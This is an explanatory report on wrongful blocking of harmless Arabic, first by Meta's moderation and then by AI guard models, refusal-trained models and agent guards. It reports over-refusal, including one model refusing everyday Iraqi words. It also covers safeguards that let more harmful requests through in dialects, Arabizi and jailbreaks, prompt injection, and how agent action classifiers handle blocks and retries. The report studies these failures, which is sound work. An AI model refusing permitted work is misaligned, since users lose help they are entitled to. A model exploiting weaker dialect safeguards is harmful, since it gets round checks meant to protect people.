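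Facebook replied that its definition of terrorism did not depend on religion or region, and that it had banned over 250 white supremacist groups, far more than governments had designated. Those bans are a good answer to the charge that it ignored the far right, but they do not remove the list's effect on Arabic speakers. Nearly 1,000 of the terrorism entries came from a US sanctions list. A former Meta employee told Elswah that the company had combined American, European and British lists and taken on their biases. Civil society groups also told BSR that Meta had left out some violent Israeli extremist groups.

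A commentary from The Century Foundation, an American think tank, cites figures from Tech Against Terrorism, which alerts companies to terrorist material. Platforms had removed 84% of the Islamist content it reported and 61% of the far-right content. The commentary suggests that lenient rules for far-right groups may explain the gap. But the figures cover only material that Tech Against Terrorism considered terrorist, so they show a difference in what platforms missed and don't measure how often platforms removed harmless posts.

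The missing Hebrew classifier had a similar effect. Meta had launched one by September 2022, but The Intercept (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data to work properly. In October 2023, Meta was removing comments from the Palestinian territories when its system was only 25% certain they broke the rules, while hostile Hebrew comments escaped that kind of automatic check.

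Reports from governments and users can direct moderators' attention in the same way. If a government mostly reports one side's posts, moderators will make most of their mistakes on that side even if they judge every post by the same standard. Israel's requests to platforms make this plausible, but outsiders cannot estimate the effect without Meta's figures.

Some users in the Maghreb told Elswah that they organised mass reporting campaigns because platforms had ignored their complaints about harassment. Others could use the same method against a harmless account. Elswah did not count wrongful removals caused by such campaigns. About half of the participants who had reported content were dissatisfied with the platforms' response, so reporting often failed to remove anything.

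### Did Arabic posts break the rules more often?

Another explanation for the difference between Arabic and Hebrew is that Arabic posts more often contained prohibited material during these crises. BSR considered Palestinians more likely to break the dangerous organisations policy, and the Meta manager's remark about hateful comments in 2023 is consistent with this explanation. But if the manager was relying on classifiers that mistook Palestinian Arabic for abuse, part of the apparent rise in hateful comments was not real.

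More violations would not directly explain more wrongful removals, though they would explain more removals overall. Suppose a system wrongly removes 2% of harmless posts. If 1% of 10,000 posts break the rules, it wrongly removes 198 posts. If 10% break the rules, it wrongly removes 180, because fewer posts are harmless.

A higher violation rate could still increase mistakes indirectly. It may come with more borderline posts, and a rise in abuse may lead a company to lower its threshold, as apparently happened at Meta in 2023. The abuse would then help explain Meta's decision, but the decision would also harm some people who had written nothing abusive.

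BSR lacked the data to settle the matter. Meta would need a random sample of Arabic and Hebrew posts from the same places and dates, including posts it had left up. Reviewers who knew each dialect would judge the posts without seeing Meta's decisions. If Meta had removed harmless posts on the same subjects equally often in both languages, differences in what people wrote would probably explain the gap. If it had removed a larger share of the harmless Arabic posts, it could apply the same threshold to both languages' original classifier scores. Any part of the gap that disappeared would be due to the threshold, and the rest would point to the classifiers or human review.

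### What is particular to Arabic

Few of these causes are unique to Arabic. Bergman and Diab expect similar labelling problems in the varieties of Malay and German, and Keleg and colleagues cite research showing racial bias in how annotators label American English. Mass reporting or a shortage of reviewers in a crisis can affect any language. The designation list also affects speakers of South Asian languages.

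Arabic is unusual because its standard form has plenty of text, enough for companies to build classifiers and use them on everyone who writes in Arabic, while the dialects people write in online have much less. Hebrew had too little data for Meta's classifier to work on Instagram comments, so Meta left it off and abuse stayed up. A language with somewhat more data can have more wrongful removals, because a company may consider its classifier good enough to switch on while it still misclassifies much of what people write.

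## Do AI models and their guardrails already block harmless Arabic?

Guard models and models trained to refuse harmful requests both learn from examples of harmful and harmless text, so scarce or badly labelled data in a dialect could cause wrongful refusals, just as it can cause wrongful removals. Tests from 2026 show that some systems refuse harmless Arabic, while others mostly err by letting harmful Arabic through. One guard model handles Standard Arabic almost the same way it handles English.

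### Seven everyday Iraqi words

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, tested 27 AI models on questions in Standard Arabic and Iraqi Arabic. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused seven of the Iraqi questions, all about everyday words and particles, including *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good"), *jahhal* ("children") and *chaykhana* (a traditional tea house). Each time, Anthropic's system returned only a notice that categorized the question as "cyber" and cited restrictions on harmful cybersecurity content.

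The same seven questions failed in all three runs, and through both Anthropic's own connection and an intermediary's. Fable 5 refused none of the 40 Standard Arabic questions that a computer could score. The other 26 models refused nothing in either variety of Arabic.

Six of the seven refusals were among the 50 Iraqi comprehension questions, a rate of 12%. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 24%, and it applies only to questions like these. The repeated runs showed that the refusals were not random, but they didn't add questions to the sample.

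The contrast with Standard Arabic is also weaker than it looks. Only 20 of the Standard Arabic questions tested comprehension. If Fable 5 refused 12% of comprehension questions in both varieties, it would refuse none of the 20 about 8% of the time. The Standard Arabic questions were not translations of the Iraqi ones, so the two sets differed in more than dialect.

Fable 5 evidently understood Iraqi Arabic, because it correctly answered nearly all the comprehension questions that it did not refuse. A separate guard probably caused the refusals. Two other Anthropic models in the test, which lacked Fable 5's extra safeguards, answered every question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, smaller AI systems check whether someone is asking Fable 5 for help with a restricted biology task, and similar classifiers cover cybersecurity. A model that understands a dialect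 well can therefore be paired with a guard that understands it poorly.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily suggest, without testing this, that Anthropic calibrated its safeguards on text that left out Iraqi Arabic, so ordinary words looked abnormal. Something similar happened with an early version of another guard model, described in Astroware AI's report *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). Its developers had translated only the harmful training examples into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Script alone can't explain the refusals of Iraqi Arabic, because Fable 5 answered questions in Standard Arabic, which uses the same script, but a classifier might learn a similar shortcut from unfamiliar words.

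The guard may instead have been too sensitive in every language. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the cybersecurity and biology filters as "quite sensitive". One user complained that the input classifier fired in a session containing only the English word "hello!", according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. This bug report is unverified, but if it is accurate, a harmless prompt could set off the filter without being in a dialect. Asking Fable 5 the seven questions again in English and Standard Arabic would help distinguish the two explanations, and would be easy because the questions are public.

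Anthropic's early data, which Interconnects quotes, showed that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to another model. This is an average over all users, most of whom presumably don't write in Iraqi Arabic, so switches could be much more common for those who do.

The effect of a block also depends on how someone reaches the model. In Anthropic's own products, the system can pass a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8. That model is less capable, but it would probably have explained what *khosh* means. A developer who connects to Fable 5 directly may get only a refusal, as Alseelawi and Aljumaily did.

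Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the Iraqi finding or announced a fix. In June 2026 it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers, but the article was about safeguards on AI development. An update in August concerned biology. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and it still tells users of all three versions to expect frequent switches to another model on cybersecurity tasks. Alseelawi and Aljumaily tested only the first version, so it is unclear whether the later ones refuse the same words.

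Each of the other 26 models answered 190 questions without a refusal, which suggests that they refuse fewer than about 2% of questions of this kind. But most of these questions were about word meanings, general knowledge and official letters, so they are a poor test of how a model treats a harmless question about a bomb or a banned group.

The benchmark does include 50 Iraqi items on sensitive subjects, such as questions with loaded premises. These items are closer to the speech that platforms wrongly remove. Human judges had not finished scoring the answers when Alseelawi and Aljumaily published their results.

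Both researchers are on a team in the Iraqi prime minister's office that is building a national language model, so they have an interest in showing that foreign models fall short. This is a small concern because the refusals came with a machine-readable notice from Anthropic, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

### The same prompts in Arabic and English

To find out whether a system blocks harmless Arabic more often than harmless English, researchers need to give it the same prompts in both languages. The closest test to this is of the two released versions of HaloGuard, which check a user's prompt before it reaches an AI model. The figures below are false-positive rates.

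| Language group | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% |

The "Arabic script" row in *HaloGuard 1.0* almost certainly covers Arabic alone, tested on largely the same prompts as English. The comparison would mean little if the prompts differed between languages. The report describes the test as internal and defines the group as Standard Arabic, Persian and Urdu, but its averages fit a different test set, PolyGuardPrompts, which consists mostly of English prompts and their translations into 16 other languages. Weighting each group by its number of languages in that set gives an average false-positive rate of 23.9% for the smaller version and 19.2% for the larger, exactly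 as reported. Arabic is the only language in the set that uses Arabic script.

On that reading, the gap between Arabic and English was 0.8 percentage points for the smaller version and 1.7 for the larger. PolyGuardPrompts has roughly 950 harmless prompts in each language, so the gaps amount to about 8 and 16 prompts, which could be chance. HaloGuard missed slightly more harmful prompts in Arabic (2.0% and 2.6%) than in English (0.3% for both versions).

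The text of the report describes a far larger gap, with the smaller version's false-positive rate for Arabic script at four to five times the English rate. But that comparison uses an English rate of 4.3% from other benchmarks. On the translated test set, the English rate was also above 20%, so almost all of the apparent gap comes from that set's harder prompts. These rates don't show how often HaloGuard would block everyday messages in any language.

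Speakers of Indic and Southeast Asian languages fared much worse than Arabic speakers. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to those languages having the smallest proportions of harmful examples in the training data, but its own breakdown shows a lower proportion for data in Arabic script (27.7%) than for Indic (28.7%) or Southeast Asian data (30.1%). Arabic script also had the smallest share of the whole training set, at 4.3%. The dialect classifiers showed a similar mismatch between data and errors.

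### Dialects and Arabizi

HaloGuard was trained on Standard Arabic and tested on machine-translated Arabic prompts, so its results are weak evidence about dialects. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) tested five models directly on several forms of Arabic. Two of the models, ALLaM and Fanar, were built mainly for Arabic. The other three, Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, are general multilingual models. All five are small and older than Claude Fable 5.

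The researchers used 520 harmless prompts, about half of them on sensitive subjects, and 210 harmful ones. Each prompt appeared in Standard Arabic, Egyptian, Levantine, Arabizi and a deliberately noisy version. Each cell below shows the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused, then the percentage of harmful ones it refused, so an ideal model would score 0 / 100.

| Model | Standard | Egyptian | Levantine | Arabizi | Noisy |
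|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 10.8 / 94.8 | 31.3 / 95.2 | 17.1 / 94.8 | 45.0 / 70.0 | 33.8 / 91.9 |
| Fanar | 5.8 / 93.3 | 7.7 / 88.1 | 5.2 / 88.1 | 3.3 / 43.8 | 8.7 / 86.2 |
| Llama 3 | 16.0 / 94.3 | 24.8 / 86.7 | 22.1 / 88.6 | 49.6 / 83.8 | 30.8 / 89.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 6.0 / 86.2 | 8.3 / 71.4 | 5.8 / 78.1 | 14.6 / 22.9 | 14.0 / 78.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 4.0 / 88.6 | 7.5 / 73.8 | 5.6 / 77.1 | 8.3 / 30.0 | 9.8 / 72.9 |

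Arabizi changed refusal rates the most, but in different directions depending on the model. Llama refused about half of the harmless Arabizi prompts. Qwen 3B refused less than a quarter of the harmful ones, so a dangerous request to it was more likely to get an answer if it was written in Arabizi.

Four of the five models refused more harmless prompts and fewer harmful ones in Arabizi than in Standard Arabic. Llama, for example, refused three times as many harmless prompts. A stricter threshold would have raised refusals of both kinds, so Llama must have been worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones in Arabizi. The fifth model, Fanar, refused fewer prompts of both kinds, which looks like leniency, but it may have failed to recognise what people were asking for.

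The changes were smaller in the dialects. All five models refused more harmless prompts in Egyptian than in Standard Arabic, and ALLaM refused nearly three times as many without refusing noticeably more harmful ones. In Levantine, three models refused more harmless prompts than in Standard Arabic and two refused slightly fewer. This is some evidence that the dialect problems found on platforms also affect AI models, including in Egyptian, which usually has more data than other dialects.

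However, AI models translated these prompts into the dialects and Arabizi, and a script added the noise. Human reviewers checked 30 prompts in each form and rated 27 of the Egyptian, 27 of the Levantine, and only 22 of the Arabizi prompts natural or mostly natural. Two of the Arabizi prompts were invalid or had changed meaning. Some refusals may therefore be reactions to odd machine-written text that few Arabic speakers would produce.

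### How far to trust the refusal counts

A guard model called Qwen3Guard, rather than people, decided whether each answer was a refusal. Zbib and colleagues compared its decisions with human judgements of 300 responses. It matched the human judgements 87.5% to 95% of the time on the other forms of Arabic, but only 77.5% of the time on Arabizi. The task was difficult for people too, as two annotators agreed on only 75% of the Arabizi responses.

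Errors on that scale make the exact Arabizi percentages unreliable, but they probably don't explain the largest changes. If the judge was wrong 22.5% of the time, its errors could shift a refusal rate by at most 22.5 points, and only if they all went the same way. Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by 34 points between Standard Arabic and Arabizi, and Qwen 3B's rate on harmful prompts fell by 63. The judge could still have been less accurate on one model's answers than on another's.

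In a balanced part of the human check, the judge underestimated how often the models refused harmless prompts (16.7%, against 23.3% counted by people) and overestimated how often they refused harmful ones (82.0% against 76.7%). If the same bias applied throughout, the models refused more harmless prompts and fewer harmful ones than the table shows.

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) also tested this kind of judge, comparing a larger version of Qwen3Guard with human labels on 1,440 Arabic responses. The model identified refusals correctly only 72.6% of the time. The sample deliberately included many responses that guards had flagged, so it was probably harder than average. Even so, an automated count of Arabic refusals could be off by more than a few percentage points.

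### What happens when developers make a model stricter

Zbib and colleagues also tested the models on AraSafe, a set of 12,077 human-written prompts, mostly in Standard Arabic. About nine in ten are harmless. The two models built mainly for Arabic refused harmless prompts most often. ALLaM refused 19.4% of them and Fanar 28.8%, while the other models refused 8% to 11%. More than three-quarters of the prompts Fanar refused were harmless. A model designed for Arabic is not necessarily better at recognising harmless Arabic, as the test of sexist comments also showed.

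Fanar had refused only 5.8% of the harmless Standard Arabic prompts in the smaller set. The same model can look cautious or permissive depending on the prompts researchers choose, so there is no single over-refusal rate for Arabic.

The researchers then tried to train each model to refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts. When they trained on refusals alone, all five models were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 30 training steps. Adding examples of helpful answers to harmless requests prevented this, and the results appear below in the same harmless / harmful format. They also tried adding Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model from Meta that does not officially support Arabic.

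| Version | ALLaM | Fanar | Llama 3 | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.4 / 86.2 | 28.8 / 74.7 | 10.6 / 79.6 | 9.5 / 71.1 | 8.3 / 69.9 |
| Original with guard | 19.4 / 86.7 | 5.4 / 82.2 | 14.0 / 81.7 | 10.1 / 72.8 | 8.8 / 71.5 |
| After training | 16.5 / 92.3 | 14.0 / 90.0 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 18.6 / 92.4 |
| After training, with guard | 16.9 / 89.2 | 22.0 / 93.7 | 18.5 / 89.9 | 14.8 / 82.4 | 11.6 / 86.9 |

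Training improved ALLaM and Fanar on both measures, but reaching the 90% target more than doubled the share of harmless prompts that Llama and the two Qwen models refused. Raising the target to 95% increased the refusal rate for harmless prompts by 8 to 23 percentage points in four models, and no tested version of Fanar reached 95%.

These gains also carried over poorly to Arabizi, perhaps because the harmful training examples were all in Standard Arabic. The trained models refused more harmful Arabizi prompts than before, but none reached 90%, and Qwen 3B reached only 34.8%. Llama also refused more harmless Arabizi prompts, up from 49.6% to 57.1%. A developer who tested Llama only in Standard Arabic would see a model close to its target and miss that it now refused most harmless Arabizi prompts.

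The guard's effect varied by model. It made the original Fanar much better on both measures, but made the trained version refuse more harmless prompts. With three of the trained models, it reduced refusals of both harmless and harmful prompts. A guard that could only add refusals would not have cut the original Fanar's refusal rate for harmless prompts from 28.8% to 5.4%, so part of the improvement must come from how the researchers combined the guard's decision with the model's own.

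A further round of training, in which models learned to prefer the better of two answers, was just as unpredictable. It increased Llama's refusal of harmless prompts from 22.0% to 31.3% but reduced Qwen 7B's from 18.6% to 13.7%. Qwen 7B's refusal of harmful prompts also fell, by about three percentage points.

### Are safeguards weaker outside English?

People usually worry that AI safeguards let too much through in languages other than English. Government AI institutes from several countries jointly tested this in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards generally worked slightly less well in the nine other languages than in English, with results within about 10% to 15% of the English ones. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The languages included Farsi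 but not Arabic, and the two models tested were fairly old, so the results are only indirect evidence about Arabic today.

A model that blocks fewer harmful requests might also refuse fewer harmless ones. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, found a pattern like this when they asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in polite language. The request is legitimate even though it contains offensive text, but the models refused between 3% and 32% of the English posts. They refused less often overall in French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean. Translating English posts into Chinese, rewriting them there and translating them back cut the refusal rate from 11.8% to 1.1%.

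The datasets contained different posts in each language, which weakens the overall comparison, but the Chinese experiment used the same English posts throughout. That experiment is good evidence that people with legitimate requests can have an easier time in a language where a safeguard is weaker. The languages tested did not include Arabic. In English, the models were especially likely to refuse posts that targeted people for their nationality, religion or political views. If the same is true in Arabic, people who study or moderate abuse about the Middle East would get more refusals because of their subject, however good the model's Arabic is.

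Abdelnasser and colleagues looked for weaker safeguards across varieties of Arabic. They translated 8,270 harmful prompts from Standard Arabic into the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan dialects, and used Qwen3Guard to count how often models gave an unsafe or borderline answer. The figures below give each category of harm equal weight.

| Model | Standard Arabic | Five dialects |
|---|---|---|
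| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 5.8% to 8.3% |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.5% to 13.6% |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1% to 26.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1.3% | 3.4% to 5.9% |

Three of the four models gave unsafe answers more often in every dialect than in Standard Arabic. The increases were small on average but large for some subjects. For prompts about violating intellectual property, Qwen 3.8's rate of unsafe answers was 3% in Standard Arabic and between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects.

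This test included no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. ALLaM 2, the only model whose average improved in the dialects, refused about 80% of all the prompts, more than Fanar 2 and Karnak 1. Zbib and colleagues found that an earlier ALLaM refused nearly a third of harmless prompts in Egyptian Arabic. ALLaM 2 may have scored well partly because it also refuses harmless prompts, but checking this would require a test that includes them.

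The guard models that Abdelnasser and colleagues checked against human judgements also made errors in both directions. PolyGuard recognised only 6.7% of the Arabic responses that people considered unsafe, so it would rarely block anything. Qwen3Guard was much better overall, agreeing with people 84.7% of the time. But in two categories, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation, the published accuracy figures imply that it flagged 58 of the 174 responses that people considered safe. The true rate would be lower, because the sample contained an unusually large number of flagged responses. Even so, the result should concern the Arabic health educators whose posts platforms already mistake for sexual content.

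About 98% of the responses in that sample were in Standard Arabic, even though five in six of the prompts were in a dialect. If other models behave similarly, a guard that checks a model's answers will mostly process Standard Arabic, while a guard that checks users' questions will have to handle whatever dialect they use. The Iraqi refusals fit this pattern, since the system stopped before answering.

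### Which systems and which Arabic

Good evidence shows that some guardrails already block harmless Arabic, but it is strongest for small, older models and for Arabizi. For the leading models of 2026, evidence of wrongful refusals is limited to seven questions and one version of one model. The evidence that safeguards miss harmful requests in dialects covers newer models and far more prompts, partly because researchers have collected many more harmful Arabic prompts than harmless ones.

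None of these tests shows that a leading model refuses harmless Arabic more often than harmless English. HaloGuard's results are the closest to a matched comparison, and they suggest that one guard blocks harmless Standard Arabic about as often as harmless English. Researchers could build a better test from one of the datasets that Abdelnasser and colleagues used, which contains harmless prompts that people translated from English into Arabic. Abdelnasser and colleagues removed those prompts because their benchmark covered only harmful requests.

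The tests also largely leave out the speech at the centre of the complaints against Meta. None has separate results for Palestinian Arabic, and the nearest substitutes are the results for Levantine, Syrian and Lebanese Arabic. The tests also don't show how often models refuse harmless questions about Hamas, prayers for the dead or the word "shaheed". AI companies have their own rules on these subjects, so their models may or may not make the same errors as Meta.

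## How would such errors affect someone who relies on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as email, databases and payment systems, and choosing each step based on earlier results. Wrongly blocking one step can stop everything that depends on it, whereas a user loses only one answer when a chatbot refuses a harmless question.

In a hypothetical case, an aid worker in Mosul runs a programme that gives cash to displaced families. Six families have written to her in Iraqi Arabic. One mother says that her children (*jahhal*) need medicine now (*hassa*), and both words appeared in the Iraqi questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. The aid worker asks her agent, also in Iraqi Arabic, to read the messages, check the names against a sanctions list, pay the families and send her a summary, none of which breaks a rule.

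### Where the checks are

A guard can check her request before it reaches the model, and can also check whatever the agent retrieves, in this case the families' messages. Developers screen retrieved text because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to hijack the agent that reads it. A guard can then check each tool call (a command the agent sends to another program, such as an order to a bank) and the final output. The provider can also monitor the whole account and restrict it after repeated flags.

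Few agents need all of these checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two in the company's programming agent. One system scans files, web pages and other tool results for injections, and adds a warning to text that looks suspicious but still passes it to the agent. A classifier then judges riskier actions before the agent takes them. In October 2026 the company said that automated review of actions would become the default in most Claude apps on several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

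The action classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text the agent has retrieved. In the aid worker's case, it could not misread a family's message and block a payment as a result, but it could misread her own request. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to act. If it mistook a polite instruction in Iraqi Arabic for a question, it might treat the payments as unauthorised.

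Each check has a rough counterpart in platform moderation:

| Check | Similar failure on a platform | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Her request | A classifier misreads a post in dialect | She can rephrase the request or write it in English |
| The families' messages | A keyword list hides harmless posts, as with #AlAqsa | She can't rephrase other people's messages, and may not know that the agent skipped one |
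| The families' names | A designation list leads to the removal of harmless posts | The question is whether two people are the same, which a date of birth can often settle |
| The payments | A classifier with a strict threshold removes harmless posts | The agent may find another way to do the same thing |
| The summary | A classifier removes a finished post | The payments have already gone out, and she can ask for the summary again |
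| Her account | Strikes add up to a restriction | She loses a tool she works with, where a platform user loses an audience |

An agent also works in private. When a platform deletes a post, its author usually finds out, and followers may notice. If a filter drops one family's message, the family may assume that the aid worker ignored it. Organisations such as 7amleh would struggle to collect such cases, because they depend on reports from people who know their content was removed. Privacy also weakens one reason for strict moderation, since a private summary can't spread to millions of people. But an agent can send money or delete files, which gives its developer a different reason to be strict.

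Current models read Arabic far better than the classifiers of 2021 did, and some developers build agent models with a focus on Arabic, as with *Jais 3* (2026). A guard that reads Arabic as well as the agent does should avoid many of the old mistakes.

Even without a guard, an agent may do worse in Arabic. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) reports that models were worse at using tools when requests were in Arabic, and worse still when the tool descriptions were also in Arabic. If an agent fills in a payment form incorrectly, a family goes unpaid, just as it would after a wrongful block. Anyone counting wrongful blocks would have to separate them from these errors.

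### Checking a name against a list

In this task, the evidence of harm to people with Arabic names is strongest for the name check. Arabic has no universally accepted system for writing names in Latin letters. *Conducting Effective Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Diligence on Non-Latin-Based Entities* (2023), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, cites a count of at least 112 spellings of Gaddafi's name. Screening software therefore looks for approximate, or "fuzzy", matches, so it also flags innocent people with similar names.

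The risk of a false match also depends on how many names on the list come from the person's own naming tradition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an innocent person's name has a one in 10,000 chance of matching any given entry from the same tradition, and never matches other entries. If the list has 3,000 Arabic names and 100 Dutch ones, an innocent person with an Arabic name has a 26% chance of at least one false match, compared with 1% for someone with a Dutch name, even though the software is equally accurate for both. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) describes a similar problem in face recognition as the "watchlist imbalance effect".

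The Dutch Human Rights Board's *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (2024) describes a similar case at the bank ING. A man transferred €100 to his own ING account and put his brother's Arabic-sounding surname in the description. ING blocked the transfer because the name partly matched one on a European sanctions list, then asked for the brother's full name, address and date of birth. When he made another transfer, ING blocked that too and asked the same questions.

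The Human Rights Board found that ING had indirectly discriminated against people of non-Dutch origin. ING's software treated every name the same way, but most names on the lists were not Dutch. The ruling isn't binding, and it concerned non-Dutch names in general. According to the passage that law professor Emanuel van Praag quotes in *Sanctiecontroles* (2024), ING's method led to many wrongful blocks. ING had no figures on how many of its blocks were correct, so the share that were wrong is unknown.

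ING argued that regulators would punish it severely for missing even one payment to a listed person, and that it had no other way to identify people who were not its customers. Van Praag largely accepts this and blames the Dutch government, whose guidance allows almost no risk. If he is right, much of the harm came from the rule itself, as with Meta's ban on "shaheed", and better matching software would prevent only some of it. He also doubts that screening payment descriptions achieves much, because someone evading sanctions is unlikely to write a listed name in one. DutchNews.nl (2025) later reported that ING had apologised and promised to ask customers fewer questions.

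Language models might make fewer false matches. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) found that the models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy matching method and detected more true matches. But the test covered only organisations' names and street addresses, from ten countries in Europe, North America and Oceania. They left out personal names because the sanctions lists contain many phonetic transliterations of them, which is also the difficulty with Arabic.

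*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) reports a more relevant test, using 12,200 fictional bank customers who included people on a sanctions list under altered names and innocent people with similar names. Fuzzy matching found every listed person whose name was spelled exactly as on the list, but missed 31% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. It also raised alerts about 1,653 innocent customers, far more than a bank would see among 12,200 ordinary customers, because Huyut deliberately included many people with similar names.

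A simple rule that cleared customers whose dates of birth conflicted with the list sent 298 innocent customers on for further investigation. Three language models sent 7, 86 and 206. They sent fewer partly because they judged when a similar name belonged to someone else. Those judgments were sometimes wrong, and the models also cleared between 1.6% and 2.2% of the listed people whom the matching software had found. The simple rule cleared none of them, once Huyut excluded 21 fictional customers with incorrectly generated dates of birth.

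The aid worker may not know the families' dates of birth. If one father shares a name with a listed man, her agent has little evidence to clear him, however good its Arabic is. Some donors require such checks on the people who receive aid. IASC, a body that coordinates aid organisations, warns in *Considerations on Screening/Vetting Persons in Need of Humanitarian Assistance* (2023) that these checks can delay assistance. According to Mark Daniel Jaeger, humanitarian transfers to regions affected by sanctions often arrive months late or fail. False name matches are only one possible cause, but the bank will probably screen the father's name again after the agent does, and may stop the transfer because of the same match.

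### How small error rates add up

The aid worker's task could involve 20 checks: one on her request, six on messages, six on names, six on payments and one on the summary. Suppose each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless items in one language and 4% in another, and any flag stops the task. These rates are illustrative, and real checks would not all be equally accurate.

If the errors are independent, a harmless task has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of passing all 20 checks at the lower rate, so the guards stop 18% of harmless tasks. At the higher rate they stop 56%. If the errors are fully correlated, so that every check fails on the same tasks, the figures stay at 1% and 4%. Most real systems probably fall in between, because guards trained on similar data are likely to misread the same dialect.

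Now suppose that the provider suspends any account with at least three flags in 100 harmless requests, and that each request has one independent chance of a flag. The results are:

| Illustrative outcome | 1% false-positive rate | 4% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task stopped, 20 independent checks | 18% | 56% |
| Task stopped, 20 fully correlated checks | 1% | 4% |
| Account suspended, 100 independent requests | 8% | 77% |

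A fourfold difference in error rates produces almost a tenfold difference in suspensions. The false strikes of May 2021 could add up in the same way. If the errors always affected the same people, only 1% or 4% of users would lose their accounts, but starting over would not help them.

An agent might instead skip a flagged item and carry on, which shifts the harm to the families. Each payment depends on three checks, one each on the family's message, name and payment. If errors are independent, each family would have a 3% chance of going unpaid at the lower error rate and about a 12% chance at the higher one.

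Claude Code takes a third approach. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. Anthropic says a false positive therefore usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user, or ends the process if it has no way to ask. This limit is the closest thing in the design to a strike, though it applies to a session and doesn't penalise the account.

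Retries work well when errors are independent. If each attempt has a 4% chance of being wrongly blocked, three blocks in a row would happen about six times in 100,000. But if the classifier misreads a phrase that the agent repeats in every attempt, three blocks are almost as likely as one. Fable 5's Iraqi refusals were repeatable in this way. An agent could get around some of these errors by writing a payment note in English, but it can't change the recipient's name.

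### What tests of agent guards have found

Measured error rates vary widely between detectors. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 prompt-injection detectors on 339 harmless tool results from 97 agent tasks. Two detectors flagged none of the results, while ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1%. If a single flag ended a task, ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more results, 31.9%, but would have stopped only 53.6% of the tasks because its errors were concentrated in fewer of them.

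One of the flagged results was a message confirming a password change, which a detector scored as certain to be an attack. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails, so it did not overflag every kind of text. Liu concludes that detectors work best on text in the same form as their training examples. The Iraqi dialect of a message could also make it unfamiliar to a detector, but Liu's tasks were in English.

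Guards that check actions make similar mistakes. At its strictest setting, the system in *Parallax* (2026) blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier trained on prompt-injection text, which mistook ordinary actions, such as sending an email, for attacks. The default setting limited that classifier's role and blocked none of the 50. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a guard blocked 32.9% of harmless tasks, and 26.3% when a second AI system reviewed its flags.

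The aid worker's payments may be especially prone to such errors. In *StepGuard* (2026), 43.6% of the 307 false positives analyzed involved harmless uses of sensitive tools.

Anthropic's results were much better. Its classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by the company's own employees, but it missed 17% of a small set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, and some of those blocks were presumably correct. The Anthropic and Gusto figures both come from Claude Code and are weak evidence of how the classifier would treat payments in Mosul.

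The best evidence on language comes from Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They took 1,220 agent steps and translated only the user's request, leaving the retrieved text and actions unchanged. They tested 19 guards in German, French and Turkish, and some also in Swahili and Amharic.

Translation barely affected the strongest guards. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, and also when the researchers removed the request, so its verdicts on this test depended on the rest of the record. Medium-sized open models blocked up to five percentage points more harmless steps after translation. Nemotron 3.5, for example, blocked about 34% of them in English and 39% in Amharic, so its general strictness was a much bigger problem than the change of language. Some smaller guards instead missed more attacks after translation.

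Some requests showed much larger changes than the average. TS-Guard, a guard built for agents, blocked 12% of the agent's steps when a user asked in English for a highly rated hotel in Paris, and 92% when the request was in Turkish. If the aid worker's daily request had the same effect on her guard, it would stop her almost every day, while the provider's average for her language could look acceptable.

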